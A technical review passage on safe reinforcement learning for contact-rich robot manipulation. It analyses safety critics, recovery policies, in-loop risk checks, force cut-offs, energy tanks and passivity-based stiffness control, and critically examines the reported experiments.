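The force limit is also built into the trained critic, because it determines which transitions count as violations. To adapt SRL-VIC to a more fragile wall, an engineer would have to relabel the data and retrain the critic. In He and Deng's system, the policy instead takes the force limit as an input. A single policy trained for limits between 6.5 and 9 N changed its insertion speed according to the limit. Their system doesn't guarantee that the force will stay within the limit either.

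### Training and its baselines

The script that collected Zhang and colleagues' offline data drew the length of each random move "in the action range", which suggests that no move was longer than 3 cm. The task policy chooses Δx and Δy separately, so its diagonal moves can be up to 4.2 cm long. If the script did stop at 3 cm, the offline data lacked these longer diagonal moves, which make up about a fifth of the displacements available to the task policy. The mixing formula raises the stiffness most for these moves, and the critic would have had to extrapolate to them until training on the task supplied examples.

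The developers then trained four systems, each in three runs of 1,500 episodes. Three of them were baselines that lacked some part of SRL-VIC.

| System | Stiffness | Critic and recovery policy | Average training time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRL-VIC | Learned | Yes | 14.5 hours | Most successes, second-fewest violations |
| Standard RL | Learned | No | 7.3 hours | Second best overall |
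| Stiff arm | Fixed, 1,000 N/m | Yes | 9.1 hours | Much worse than SRL-VIC |
| Soft arm | Fixed, 300 N/m | Yes | 68.3 hours | Fewest violations, but stuck at the obstacles |

The soft arm had the fewest violations because its spring can pull with only about 9 N along one axis, less than half of the 20 N limit. This weak pull is also why the arm got stuck, which a comparison of violations alone would miss. The training time is consistent with the arm getting stuck, because a stuck arm uses all 500 actions, whereas an episode ends early if the arm succeeds or exceeds the limit.

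SRL-VIC still broke the force limit many times while learning. Its developers do not report totals, but their graph of the ratio of successes to violations has an axis marked up to 6. If nearly every episode ended in a success or a violation, even a ratio of 6 would mean more than 200 violations in 1,500 episodes. The appendix to Zhang's thesis reports that the violation rate fell from 100 per cent to below 5 per cent over 200,000 training steps. The final policy completed 100 simulated runs in its training maze without a violation.

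The comparison with standard RL shows that the safety components helped in combination, but not how much each contributed. SRL-VIC had a safety critic, a recovery policy and 40,018 transitions of offline data, and standard RL had none of these. Another useful baseline would have kept the safety critic but replaced the learned recovery policy with a simple rule, such as halving the displacement and setting the stiffness to 300 N/m. The paper also does not report how often the recovery policy took over, so the final policy may have rarely needed it.

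Varying the stiffness worked better than fixing it at either end of the range, but the two fixed-stiffness baselines don't show whether it would beat a well-chosen value in between, such as 600 N/m, at which the robot could push with 18 N along one axis. Martín-Martín and colleagues found that a fixed medium stiffness did as well as a variable one at opening a door. The design also lacks a system with fixed stiffness and no recovery policy, so it can't show whether learned stiffness makes the recovery policy more effective or whether each helps independently.

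He and Deng did test a middle value in their insertion task. With the gain fixed at the midpoint of its range, 50.1 per cent of attempts succeeded without exceeding the force limit, compared with 85.8 per cent for the learned system. But the gain ranged only from 1,400 to 1,700 (not in N/m, because it sets an acceleration rather than a force). In calibration trials, raising the gain from lowest to highest increased the 95th percentile of peak force by only 1.3 N and hardly changed the median. The learned system could also slow the insertion, so its advantage may come more from controlling speed than from adjusting stiffness.

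### What the risk scores respond to

To examine the critic, Zhang and colleagues commanded 200 moves in simulation with random lengths, directions and stiffness values, and recorded the critic's score for each. Longer moves and higher stiffness tended to score higher. The score also jumped when the measured force jumped, although it did not simply follow the force.

These tendencies make sense because a long move with a stiff spring pushes harder. A much simpler rule would show them too. It could multiply the stiffness by the displacement to get the force the spring would exert if the peg were blocked, and reject the move if that force was too high. The developers did not compare the critic with such a rule. A learned critic might do better by using the direction of the contact force, because pulling away from a wall is safer than pushing into it. However, the plots do not separate the two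 directions.

The plots also don't mark which moves broke the force limit, so they can't show whether the high scores were correct. In the thesis, the risk axis is marked from 0.2 to 1. If most of the scores lay in that range, they were probably much too high to be probabilities, since fewer than one in 200 similar moves caused a violation in the offline data. The scores could still rank actions correctly by risk, but the threshold would not correspond to any particular chance of a violation.

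### On the real arm

Zhang and colleagues transferred the trained policy to a Franka arm without further training on the hardware, and it succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. In the failed attempt, the peg got stuck at a turn. They attribute this to imprecise force readings and differences between simulated and real physics.

They retrained the policy in simulation with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise added to its observations. This noise drifts away from zero and gradually returns, so successive errors are similar, as they are when a sensor drifts. The retrained policy succeeded in all 6 attempts, but there were too few attempts to show that the noise was responsible. If both policies were equally reliable, the only failure in the 11 attempts would still have a 5 in 11 chance of being among the original policy's five.

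In the real tests, the channel was 84.6 cm long, compared with 70.4 cm in simulation, and piles of 50 to 150 loose bolts replaced the three balls. The policy also completed the first real maze with pegs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm in diameter, although it had trained only with a 3 cm peg. A 4 cm peg leaves 1 cm of free space in the channel.

Measurements from these runs give the clearest evidence that the policy adapts its stiffness to contact. Without obstacles, the arm stiffened along the main axis only at the curves, where the peg touched the wall. With bolts in the channel, it also stiffened in the section where they lay. This difference shows that the task policy had not just learned to stiffen in the middle of the maze, which it could have done because its inputs include position and the simulated obstacles were always in the middle.

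The policy increases stiffness when the measured force rises. This helps the robot move a pile of bolts, but it also makes the next push more forceful when the obstacle is a solid wall. The critic has to detect when stiffening is unsafe using only the wrench.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the curves and added short wall segments in new places. The policy completed most of these mazes, but in one with a new shape it could not find the exit, though it stayed within the force limit. The researchers conclude that the safety components generalise to new wall positions, but that the task policy does not generalise to every shape, having trained in a single maze.

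This is what one would expect if hiding the position from the critic worked as intended, but there are other possible explanations. The task policy also receives the wrench and may itself have learned to push gently against walls. A lost peg that makes small moves in a corner may never come close to the force limit, even without a critic. Running the same policy in the new mazes with the critic switched off would have helped distinguish these explanations.

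### Later tests of the design

The developers have since used versions of SRL-VIC as a baseline for their own newer systems, with very different results. For *Bresa*, they trained one version 12 times, for 500 episodes each time, with a force limit of 30 N. The runs averaged 10.5 successes and 271.1 violations, so more than half of all episodes ended in a violation and only about one in fifty succeeded. The best three runs averaged 30.7 successes and 260.7 violations.

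The baseline differed from the 2024 experiment in having a third as many episodes, fewer actions per episode, different inputs and a different threshold. The original system may also have done badly in its first 500 episodes. Still, the best three runs had nearly three times as many successes as the average of all 12, which shows how much the outcome can depend on chance. The 2024 results come from only three runs per system, too few to measure that variation.

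In the energy-limited study, the baseline did much better. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the 40 N limit and no energy constraints. Their risk discount of 0.85 and threshold of 0.65 would let an exact critic look ahead two steps. They then tested three of the trained policies 100 times each in simulation, and all 300 runs succeeded without a force violation. The higher force limit probably explains part of this, because it makes most slow pushes harmless whatever the critic predicts.

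Independent comparisons of SRL-VIC are still lacking. He and Deng discuss it as related work, but their experiments compare their own system only with reduced versions of itself and with a fixed gain. *ContactRL* (2025), which concerns robots that touch people, objects more generally to relying on variable impedance for safety. Adjusting stiffness and damping gives no formal guarantee on the maximum force, and the result depends on the impedance of the person's hand, which varies between people.

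## Checking risk inside the control loop

In SRL-VIC, Zhang and colleagues' critic scores each action once, before the arm starts to move. That score can be out of date a few centimetres later, because noise may push the arm off its path, the motors may respond late, or a loose obstacle may jam. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats safety during execution as a separate layer because such problems appear only once an action is under way. In the maze, the critic also has no information about the next wall until the peg touches it, often midway through an action.

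Contact force can rise a lot between two decisions. An appendix to Zhang's thesis gives a rate of 10 decisions a second. If a wall blocks the peg while the controller steadily advances the target by 3 cm in the 0.1 s between decisions, the force from a 1,000 N/m spring rises at 300 N per second, from 0 to 30 N before the critic's next score.

*Bresa*, by three of SRL-VIC's four developers, moves the critic into the control loop, which runs 100 times a second according to the same appendix. They compare this to a reflex, which the spinal cord triggers without waiting for the brain.

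### The reflex step by step

1. The task policy chooses an action, which in the maze is a displacement and two stiffness values.
2. The controller draws a straight line to the target and picks the next small step along it.
3. The critic scores that small step from the latest measured state.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the program abandons the rest of the action and the recovery policy chooses the next one.
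5. Otherwise, the arm carries out the small step and the program returns to step 2. The action ends when the arm is within 2 mm of its target, when time runs out or when the episode ends.

The time limit is necessary because an arm can never reach a target behind a wall.

Bresa applies the switching rule from Recovery RL many times per action. Its published algorithm, however, also applies the same check to the recovery policy's action. If the critic rejects the first small step of that action too, the arm doesn't carry out the step and the recovery policy has to choose again. That policy is deterministic, so it will propose the same action until the measured state or the networks change.

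### Learning from interrupted actions

If the task policy asks for a 30 mm move and the reflex stops it after 8 mm, Bresa stores an 8 mm move in the training data, because recording a 30 mm move with a harmless outcome would mislead the critic. Its developers found in preliminary tests that this worked better. With this method, unlike Recovery RL's relabelling, the task policy learns nothing about the part of the move that the arm never made.

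Storing the executed move works better for navigation than for contact tasks. Bresa defines the executed move as the change in the arm's position, which is tiny when the arm is pressing on a wall. If the arm's target is 3 cm inside the wall, the force can reach 30 N while the recorded displacement is nearly zero. If Bresa applies this definition unchanged in the maze, such records omit the distance between the arm and its target, which produced the force, so the critic has to rely on the wrench and the stiffness.

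The second change was to add more small moves to the offline data, which the developers call "minorization". A critic in the control loop mostly scores small steps, and one trained equally on moves of all sizes gave poor results. For the navigation task, they shrank a quarter of the moves to the size of a single small step. For the maze, they drew sizes from an exponential distribution cut off at 3 cm. This favours small moves only mildly, with about 62 per cent shorter than 1.5 cm, compared with 50 per cent under uniform sampling.

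For the navigation task, safe transitions were also discarded until violations made up at least 5 per cent of the data, which left 5,000 violations in 100,000 transitions. Like oversampling violations, this raises the critic's scores, so the scores can no longer be read as probabilities.

### Results against the slower check

In the navigation task, a point crosses an area of 100 by 80 units with six obstacles. One action can move it 3 units in each direction, in steps of 0.2 units, each with a random error. The baseline made the same kind of check once per action. Both methods used a threshold of 0.30. In the maze, the threshold was 0.45 and the force limit was 30 N. The table gives averages per training run, over 12 runs unless noted.

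| Task | Check | Episodes | Successes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Once per action | 120 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Navigation | Every small step | 120 | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Maze | Once per action | 500 | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Maze | Every small step | 500 | 81.6 | 165.6 |
| Maze, best 3 runs | Once per action | 500 | 30.7 | 260.7 |
| Maze, best 3 runs | Every small step | 500 | 236.3 | 148.0 |

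In navigation, Bresa's main gain over the baseline was more successes. The baseline rarely collided, but it ran out of time in about 105 of 120 episodes. One possible reason is that the baseline checks a long move once and must accept or reject all of it, whereas Bresa can carry out the safe part first. When the discounts were varied, however, the paper describes the two methods as having similar numbers of successes, with Bresa causing far fewer violations. Whether Bresa's advantage is more successes or fewer violations therefore seems to depend on the settings.

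The noise tests more directly support checking risk during execution. Bresa improved the ratio of successes to violations by 292 per cent at the usual noise level, 750 per cent at twice that level and 656 per cent at four times. The larger gains under added noise are consistent with the expectation that a check made only at the start should work less well when the path is less predictable.

In the maze, the faster check reduced violations by 39 per cent, but a third of training episodes still ended in a violation. The developers then took the policy from the best of the 12 runs and tested it 200 times in simulation. It succeeded 196 times and broke the force limit twice.

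After its training was extended to 1,500 episodes, that policy was transferred to a real Franka arm, where it completed 10 consecutive runs without a violation, some with added obstacles and some with a person pushing the arm with a stick. The slower check was not tested on the real arm, so these runs show that the policy transfers but not how much the reflex contributes.

### Accepting, correcting or replacing an action

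Bresa trains its task policy and critic together, but engineers may have to protect a policy they can't retrain. A policy may also still violate constraints often after safety training. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that a robot policy fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations violated constraints in 52.6 per cent of 900 episodes, down from 71.1 per cent before fine-tuning. To reduce these violations, it adds a fast check on each predicted action and a slower recovery routine for failed subtasks.

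A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology develops a more graded response. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, put a critic with two outputs around a frozen policy. One output estimates the risk of a collision. The other estimates a running cost that rises when the robot is near an obstacle, heads towards it or is likely to come too close within the next few steps. The guardrail then has three responses:

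- **Accept.** The action goes ahead if it doesn't move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, or if the estimated risk is low.
- **Correct.** At moderate risk, or when the critic's two networks disagree strongly, the program samples 64 or 96 nearby actions and refines the best four. It uses the result only if the estimated collision risk falls by at least 0.0005.
- **Replace.** If the collision risk is high and the robot is very close to an obstacle, a recovery policy changes the action.

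The thresholds depend on the task. In the simulated mazes, correction can begin at a collision risk of 0.30 if the second output is also high, or at 0.40 regardless of the second output. Replacement begins at 0.50. In a task where an arm lifts an object over a wall, the three thresholds are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97.

The required improvement of 0.0005 is much smaller than any plausible error in a learned critic, so an accepted correction may not actually be safer. If the search finds no acceptable correction, the guardrail executes the original action despite its risk.

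| Simulated task | Episodes with a collision, policy alone | With guardrail | Task success, policy alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Reaching past obstacles | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lifting an object over a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The report of zero collisions in the reaching task is doubtful. The thesis counts a clearance of 20 mm or less as a collision, yet gives an average closest approach of 13.2 mm with the guardrail. If clearance and closest approach measure the same distance, the zero and the 13.2 mm average can't both be right. The results for the two arm tasks also each come from a single training run.

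The lifting task gives the best evidence for correcting actions before replacing them. With a threshold of 0.5, Recovery RL collided in 6 per cent of episodes but never completed the task. At 0.8, it succeeded in 92 per cent but collided in 97 per cent. The guardrail without its correction stage collided in 28 per cent of 150 episodes. The full version collided in about 13 per cent of 150, with the same task success.

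In the mazes, a hand-written geometric rule led to more episodes with a collision than the guardrail did, but slightly fewer total collisions in the medium maze and 28 per cent fewer in the large one.

This design would be hard to use in SRL-VIC's maze because it needs the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, which a robot without a camera doesn't know. Chen and Nan also say that the search for corrections is the main barrier to real-time use. Bresa's check needs only one score per small step, so it is much easier to run at 100 Hz.

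Successful interventions can also bias a critic that keeps learning. If the guardrail prevents a collision, the new data contain a dangerous state followed by a safe outcome. Chen and Nan warn that the critic may gradually come to underestimate the danger of such states.

### Faster reactions and false alarms

When a wall blocks the peg, checking risk every 10 ms instead of every 100 ms means the spring force rises by 3 N between checks instead of 30 N, which leaves time to interrupt the push. But when a moving arm hits a rigid wall, the force can peak within a few milliseconds, so only a warning before contact or a slower approach would help.

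The risk discount applies per step, so checking risk more often doesn't necessarily extend the critic's look-ahead in time. With Bresa's maze settings, an exact critic predicts risk two steps ahead, which is 200 ms if each step is a full decision but 20 ms if each is one control cycle. Bresa's data mix complete and interrupted actions, so its look-ahead has no fixed duration.

The same network also estimates the risk at every check. If it fails to detect a danger, it will usually fail again 10 ms later, because the input has barely changed. The faster check helps most when the measurements change during the action, as when the wrench jumps at first contact.

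Each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the critic wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe steps and its errors are independent, checking ten times per action interrupts 9.6 per cent of safe actions. Errors in neighbouring checks tend to occur together, so the real increase is smaller. According to Zhang's appendix, the reflex fired on about 15 per cent of control steps after training, which includes both useful interruptions and false alarms.

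Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured this trade-off for a system that predicts task failures rather than excessive force. With a threshold set separately for each moment, the system caught 91 per cent of failures but also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. With a threshold band calibrated over whole runs, it caught 72 per cent of failures and flagged 16 per cent of successful runs. The separate thresholds gave earlier warnings, on average 30 per cent of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 47 per cent for the band.

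Römer and colleagues also found that combining scores from several recent moments greatly reduced false alarms, with only a slight delay. That works for failures that develop slowly, but a force that reaches its limit in 100 ms leaves little time to wait for confirmation.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a monitor on scores from complete successful runs to limit the chance of any false alarm in a new one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar bound and notes that it assumes the new runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. Neither bound limits how many dangers the monitor misses.

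A monitor can also appear safer simply because it stops the robot more often. *WAtcher* (2026), which checks a whole sequence of commands before the arm starts it, avoids this problem by comparing learned monitors at the same rejection rate. Bresa's comparison fixes the threshold in each task, so the two methods it compares may have interrupted the robot at very different rates.

### A plain force cut-off

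A simpler safeguard stops the arm when the measured force passes a fixed value. It needs no training data, and engineers can predict when it will act. However, it acts only after the force has risen.

*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cut-off on a low-cost arm. It stops a motion when the force exceeds 1 N for three samples in a row, or immediately above 5 N. Over 85 stops, the median peak force was 5.9 N. The arm receives commands only 20 times a second and has no force sensor, so software estimates the force from how far the joints lag behind their targets. An arm with a force sensor and more frequent commands should overshoot less, but designers would still have to set the cut-off below the real force limit.

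In SRL-VIC's maze, a cut-off at 20 N would be 10 N below Bresa's 30 N limit. With a check every 10 ms, the blocked spring's force would reach at most 23 N before the cut-off triggered, and the controller would have another 23 ms to stop the rise. This calculation excludes the force of the impact, which could exceed the limit before a cut-off or a critic responded.

Bresa's developers prefer a learned critic because it "enables force contacts subject to other conditions". A 20 N cut-off would stop a useful push against an obstacle that needs 22 N to move, and it might also stop the arm from withdrawing from a wall. A critic can account for the direction and stiffness of the next step and reject a dangerous push while the force is still low.

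*A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) detects unexpected collisions and keeps their force small. The developers make a related objection to this approach, which is that it assumes the forces expected from the impedance controller are safe. In the maze, even an intended push can be too strong.

These are good reasons to want more than a cut-off, but Bresa's experiments did not include a cut-off, so they don't show that the learned critic does better than one. Designers could also use both, since a cut-off close to the limit would catch some of the slowly building forces that the critic missed and would seldom interrupt a useful push.

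## Keeping contact stable while stiffness changes

A force cut-off and a safety critic both guard against too much force, but an arm can bounce against a surface without reaching the force limit. If a peg hits a wall five times a second and each contact peaks at 18 N, it never breaks a 20 N limit, so a yes-or-no cost stays at zero. The bouncing can grow if the controller keeps adding energy to the contact, which it can do by changing the stiffness.

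### How stiffening adds energy

A virtual spring with stiffness K, stretched by a distance x, stores ½Kx² of energy. If K and x both change, the stored energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = K · x · (dx/dt) + ½ · (dK/dt) · x²

The first term is the ordinary exchange of energy between a spring and whatever moves its ends. The second appears only because software changes the stiffness. When a policy raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m with the target 3 cm ahead of the arm, the stored energy rises from 0.135 to 0.45 J. The controller alone supplies the extra 0.315 J, enough to set a 3 kg mass moving at 0.46 m/s.

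A single change of this size may do little harm, but repeated changes can build up an oscillation. Suppose a spring's stiffness is 1,000 N/m while it pulls a mass towards the resting point and 300 N/m while the mass moves away. Without damping, each swing goes 1.8 times as far as the last. With the damping ratio of 0.707 used in the maze, each swing of a 1 kg mass would be 8 per cent as large as the last, so the motion would die out.

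Kronander (2015) likewise notes in *Control and Learning of Compliant Manipulation Skills* that reasonable stiffness changes seldom cause trouble in practice. However, designers can't tell in advance how small or slow the changes have to be. In *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control*, Kronander and Billard (2016) showed that some stiffness schedules make a simulated arm unstable even when it touches nothing.

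Contact can also destabilise a controller that is stable on its own. Hogan's *Interaction Stability* gives the example of a motor that pushes a mass m, held by a spring k and a damper b, with a force that grows as the position error accumulates. If cg is the combined gain of motor and controller, the system is stable only if m < bk/(cg). Attaching an object increases the moving mass, and if the total exceeds bk/(cg), oscillations grow.

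### What passivity promises

A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. For a robot touching something, this means

S(t₁) − S(t₀) ≤ ∫ F · v dt

where S is the stored energy, F the external force on the arm, v the velocity at the point of contact, and the integral runs from t₀ to t₁. A spring and damper with constant settings and a fixed target satisfy this condition.

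Passivity is useful because it requires no model of the wall. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) explains that a passive robot in contact with a passive object can't produce an unbounded amount of energy. Walls and loose bolts are passive objects. If a robot is not passive, there is some passive object that would destabilise it.

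However, passivity limits energy, not peak force, so a passive arm can still exceed its force limit. For example, a fixed spring that presses on a wall with 30 N is passive. In an impact, the peak force also depends on the surface. If a moving arm has 0.3 J of kinetic energy and the surface absorbs all of it like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at √(2 · 0.3 · k). That is about 24 N for a soft surface of 1,000 N/m and about 245 N for a hard one of 100,000 N/m. An arm can also bounce without exceeding its force limit.

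Moving the target is a second source of energy, even when the stiffness stays constant. At 1,000 N/m, placing a new target 3 cm ahead of the arm puts 0.45 J into the spring. In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) count this energy separately from the energy a person supplies by pushing the arm. A policy that chooses a new target ten times a second can keep adding energy this way.

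### Energy tanks

The usual way to make a variable spring passive is to limit the energy the controller can use. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013) developed such a method in *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* and tested it on a puncturing task, where the stiffness changed as a needle passed through layers of tissue. The tank is a number in software, measured in joules, that tracks how much energy the controller has left. It falls when the controller uses energy and, in many designs, rises when damping removes energy from the arm.

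In the basic version that Zanella and colleagues describe, the controller subtracts the work done by the motors in each control cycle from the energy in the tank. This work is the torque at each joint times the angle the joint turned, summed over the joints. If the tank is nearly empty, the controller sets its torque to zero. The calculation is exact if the torque stays constant during the cycle, and it works for any policy, learned or not.

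Any finite energy budget, however large, makes the robot formally passive. But a controller that released 6 J at once could accelerate a 3 kg mass to 2 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that overfilling the tank preserves the proof of passivity without making the robot safe. They recommend estimating the least energy the task needs and filling the tank accordingly, so that if it runs empty, something has probably gone wrong.

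Kronander objects that, with a tank, nobody can guarantee beforehand that the arm will carry out a given stiffness schedule, because whether the tank permits a change in stiffness depends on how the arm has moved so far.

### Energy limits in the maze

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues added an energy tank to SRL-VIC's maze system to track the work that the virtual spring does on the arm. They also limited the rate at which the spring can deliver energy, so that the arm could not use its whole energy allowance in one burst.

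During training, these limits work like the force limit. Emptying the tank or exceeding the flow limit counts as a violation and ends the episode, and the safety critic learns to predict it. When the trained policy is in use, a filter between the policy and the motors enforces the limits directly:

- If the spring would deliver energy too fast, the filter scales down the torques. At 1.5 W with a limit of 0.5 W, they fall to a third.
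- If the tank would run empty, the filter keeps the stiffness at its last value.

Zhang and colleagues left the filter out of training because it would correct violations before the policy could learn from them. Zanella and colleagues trained with the tank active and ended the episode when it was empty. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) also describes a system that keeps a tank active during both learning and use, and reports tests on pushing a box and sliding through a maze. An active tank makes more sense when a real arm does the learning, because violations in simulation do no damage.

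Zhang and colleagues left the tank level out of the critic's input to keep that input compact, so the same wrench gets the same risk score whether 5 J or 0.1 J remain. The critic can learn which moves use a lot of energy, but it can't detect when the budget is about to run out. Sauté RL avoids this problem by adding the remaining budget to the state.

The developers tried budgets of 4 to 10 J and flow limits of 0.3 to 0.7 W, with ten training runs for each setting. Tighter limits generally led to fewer successes during training. Force violations mostly became rarer as the budget shrank and disappeared once there was a flow limit. This is partly because an energy violation ends the episode, sometimes before the force can build up.

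They then tested three trained policies per setting in simulation, running each one 100 times without the filter. They tested each policy only under the limits it had trained with.

| Energy limits in training and test | Successes in 300 runs | Force violations | Energy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | Not counted |
| 4 J | 274 | 0 | 26 |
| 8 J | 298 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 186 | 0 | 7 |

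In the last row, 107 runs ended in neither success nor a violation, so the arm probably ran out of time. The three policies in that row also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 40 successes per 100 runs.

In a second test, the same limits of 6 J and 0.5 W applied to every policy. The policies trained only on force did worst without the filter because they consistently exceeded the flow limit, but they completed the maze every time with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce passive policies and that the filter is needed even after training with energy limits.

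The conclusion is sound, since nothing in ordinary training enforces passivity, but the test does not show that those policies were unstable. Under a flow limit of 0.5 W, an arm pushing with 10 N can move at only 5 cm/s, and these policies had trained without such a limit. The published counts cover energy and force violations, not oscillation or bouncing.

The same test shows that energy limits do not replace a force limit. With the filter active, no policy broke an energy limit, but the policies trained with 8 J exceeded the force limit twice. This can happen partly because of how the tank counts energy. When the arm presses against a wall without moving, the spring does no work, so raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m takes no energy from the tank. But if the target is 3 cm inside the wall, the force rises from 9 to 30 N.

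The filter also doesn't fully enforce the energy limit. When the tank is empty, the filter stops the stiffness from rising, but the policy can still move the target, so the spring can keep doing work at a rate up to the flow limit. Zanella and colleagues' rule prevents this by cutting the torque, though an arm that loses all its torque can't finish the task.

Training with energy limits made the policies use less energy. With the filter active, policies trained only on force used up their energy budget fastest, and those trained with a 4 J limit used the least energy. Policies trained with an 8 J limit used less energy than the force-only policies and finished slightly sooner.

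On a real Franka arm, the best policy from each setting made three attempts with the filter. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine of their attempts. The force-only policy failed once, when it pushed too hard at a turn. Even if all four policies were equally reliable, a single failure would have a one in four chance of falling to the force-only policy. The paper is also unclear about the failure, because a caption calls the behaviour non-passive while the text says the filter kept this policy passive. If the text is right, this was another case of high force within the energy limits.

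### Exploring only certified stiffness schedules

A tank intervenes while the arm is moving, but another approach lets the learning program try only stiffness schedules known to be stable. In *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and Prakash (2025) do this with Certified Gaussian-Manifold Sampling, which uses a stability condition from Kronander and Billard.

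Ordinary energy is a poor basis for such a condition, because any increase in stiffness adds energy when the spring is stretched and the arm is momentarily still. Kronander and Billard therefore use a modified energy that combines position and velocity. For one direction of motion, with mass m, damping D and a positive constant α, it is

V = ½m(v + αx)² + ½(K + αD − α²m)x²

where x is now the position error and v its rate of change. With no external force, the equation of motion gives

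dV/dt = (αm − D) · v² + ½ · (dK/dt + α · dD/dt − 2αK) · x²

V can't grow if neither bracket is positive, which gives the two parts of the condition:

αm ≤ D

dK/dt + α · dD/dt ≤ 2αK

The condition does not depend on where the arm is or how fast it moves, so engineers can check a schedule before running it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a schedule that fails it may still be stable.

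In the maze settings, with a 1 kg mass and the usual damping rule, α can be as high as 24.5, so the stiffness can rise from 300 N/m at up to about 7,350 N/m per second. A steady increase to 1,000 N/m over 0.1 s just meets the condition, but an instant jump does not. With a 3 kg mass and the same damping, the increase would have to take about 0.19 s.

To make every trial satisfy the condition, Kumar and Prakash don't sample stiffness and damping directly. In one dimension, their program samples two quantities, s₁ and s₂, that vary over time, and calculates

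D = αm + s₁²

dK/dt = 2αK − α · dD/dt − s₂²

Squares are never negative, so both inequalities hold whatever the program samples. The program can then improve the motion and the stiffness schedule by trial and error, without a safety critic or a penalty for instability.

Kumar and Prakash tested the method on a Franka arm that hands a stationery organiser to a seated person. The arm had to pass through an intermediate point to avoid an obstacle. Training took 50 updates in simulation, each based on 12 trials. With the condition enforced throughout, the cost fell steadily, and the arm became stiffer near the intermediate point and softer afterwards.

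In the comparison, they enforced the condition only up to the intermediate point. The cost still fell, but the later part of the schedule violated the condition, the stiffness grew without bound and the arm oscillated. On the real arm, the motion was unstable enough to risk hitting the person or the surroundings. The cost mainly rewarded accuracy near the intermediate point, so it barely penalised instability afterwards. A different cost might have discouraged some of this behaviour, but the experiment shows that a falling cost is not evidence of stability.

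The certified schedules changed stiffness slowly because Kumar and Prakash set α to only 0.05. With constant damping, stiffness can rise by at most about 10 per cent per second, so going from 300 to 1,000 N/m takes at least 12 s. That rate may suit a ten-second handover, but it is far too slow for a maze in which the policy must respond to each new contact.

They also prove that tracking error stays bounded if modelling errors are bounded. Their proof requires the second inequality to hold with a margin larger than 2α times the highest stiffness in the schedule, which makes dK/dt + α · dD/dt negative at all times. With α at 0.05, each 1 N/m rise in stiffness would require damping to fall by more than 20 N·s/m. The proof therefore covers almost no schedule that stiffens the arm, and it does not cover the one in their own experiment.

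The main limitation, which Kumar and Prakash state, is that the stability condition covers free motion but not contact. They therefore can't apply the method directly to contact-rich tasks and leave that extension to future work.

### Stability during contact

Two methods from 2026 do account for external forces. In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) offset the energy added by stiffening by reducing the arm's virtual mass, so that it behaves as if it were lighter and has less kinetic energy when moving. Their controller solves a small optimisation problem a thousand times a second to keep the system passive while staying as close as possible to the requested changes in stiffness and virtual mass.

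On a real arm, the controller followed a stiffness that jumped between 400 and 600 N/m. With an energy tank, the arm could follow the same schedule for only about 15 s because the tank ran empty. In simulation, the schedule also violated Kronander and Billard's condition when the virtual mass was above 1.5 kg.

The method needs an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the external force. Because it measures velocity relative to the target, its energy balance leaves out the energy that a moving target supplies. When the arm and target are both still, neither damping nor a lower virtual mass removes energy, so the controller can't increase the stiffness along the direction in which the spring is stretched. For example, an arm stuck against an obstacle couldn't stiffen to push it aside.

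Mühlbauer and colleagues let the requested stiffness change in any way, including when a learned model chooses it, but limit how much of it takes effect. One version multiplies the spring's stretch by a factor d between 0 and 1, which multiplies its force by d². If a policy raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the arm is stuck 3 cm short of its target and no energy is coming in, d falls to 0.55 and the force stays at 9 N.

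This prevents the sudden increase in force that Zhang and colleagues' tank would allow, but it also prevents the arm from moving an obstacle that needs 12 N. Mühlbauer and colleagues designed their method mainly for robots guided by a person, who supplies the energy. For robots that move on their own, they add an initial energy budget. In this example, raising the force to 12 N would take 0.045 J, while raising it to 30 N would take 0.3 J.

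Neither method uses a reinforcement learning policy to choose the stiffness. *CR-VLA-Force* (2026) still lists the close coupling of variable-compliance controllers with learned policies as an open research problem.

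## Limits enforced by the controller

Besides limiting energy, engineers can have the controller clip any stiffness or displacement a learned policy outputs to a permitted range before the motors respond. This guarantees limits only on the values the controller sets directly, not on contact force, which also depends on the surface and the arm's motion.

### A ceiling on steady force

Suppose the controller caps the stiffness at K_max and never lets the target lie more than Δ_max from the arm along any axis. When the arm and its target are both at rest, the force along each axis is

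|F| = K · |x_d − x| ≤ K_max · Δ_max

With SRL-VIC's nominal limits of 1,000 N/m and 3 cm, the ceiling is 30 N per axis, or 42 N in total when both horizontal axes are at their limits. (SRL-VIC's mixing formula stiffens diagonal moves, which raises these figures to 42 N and 60 N.)

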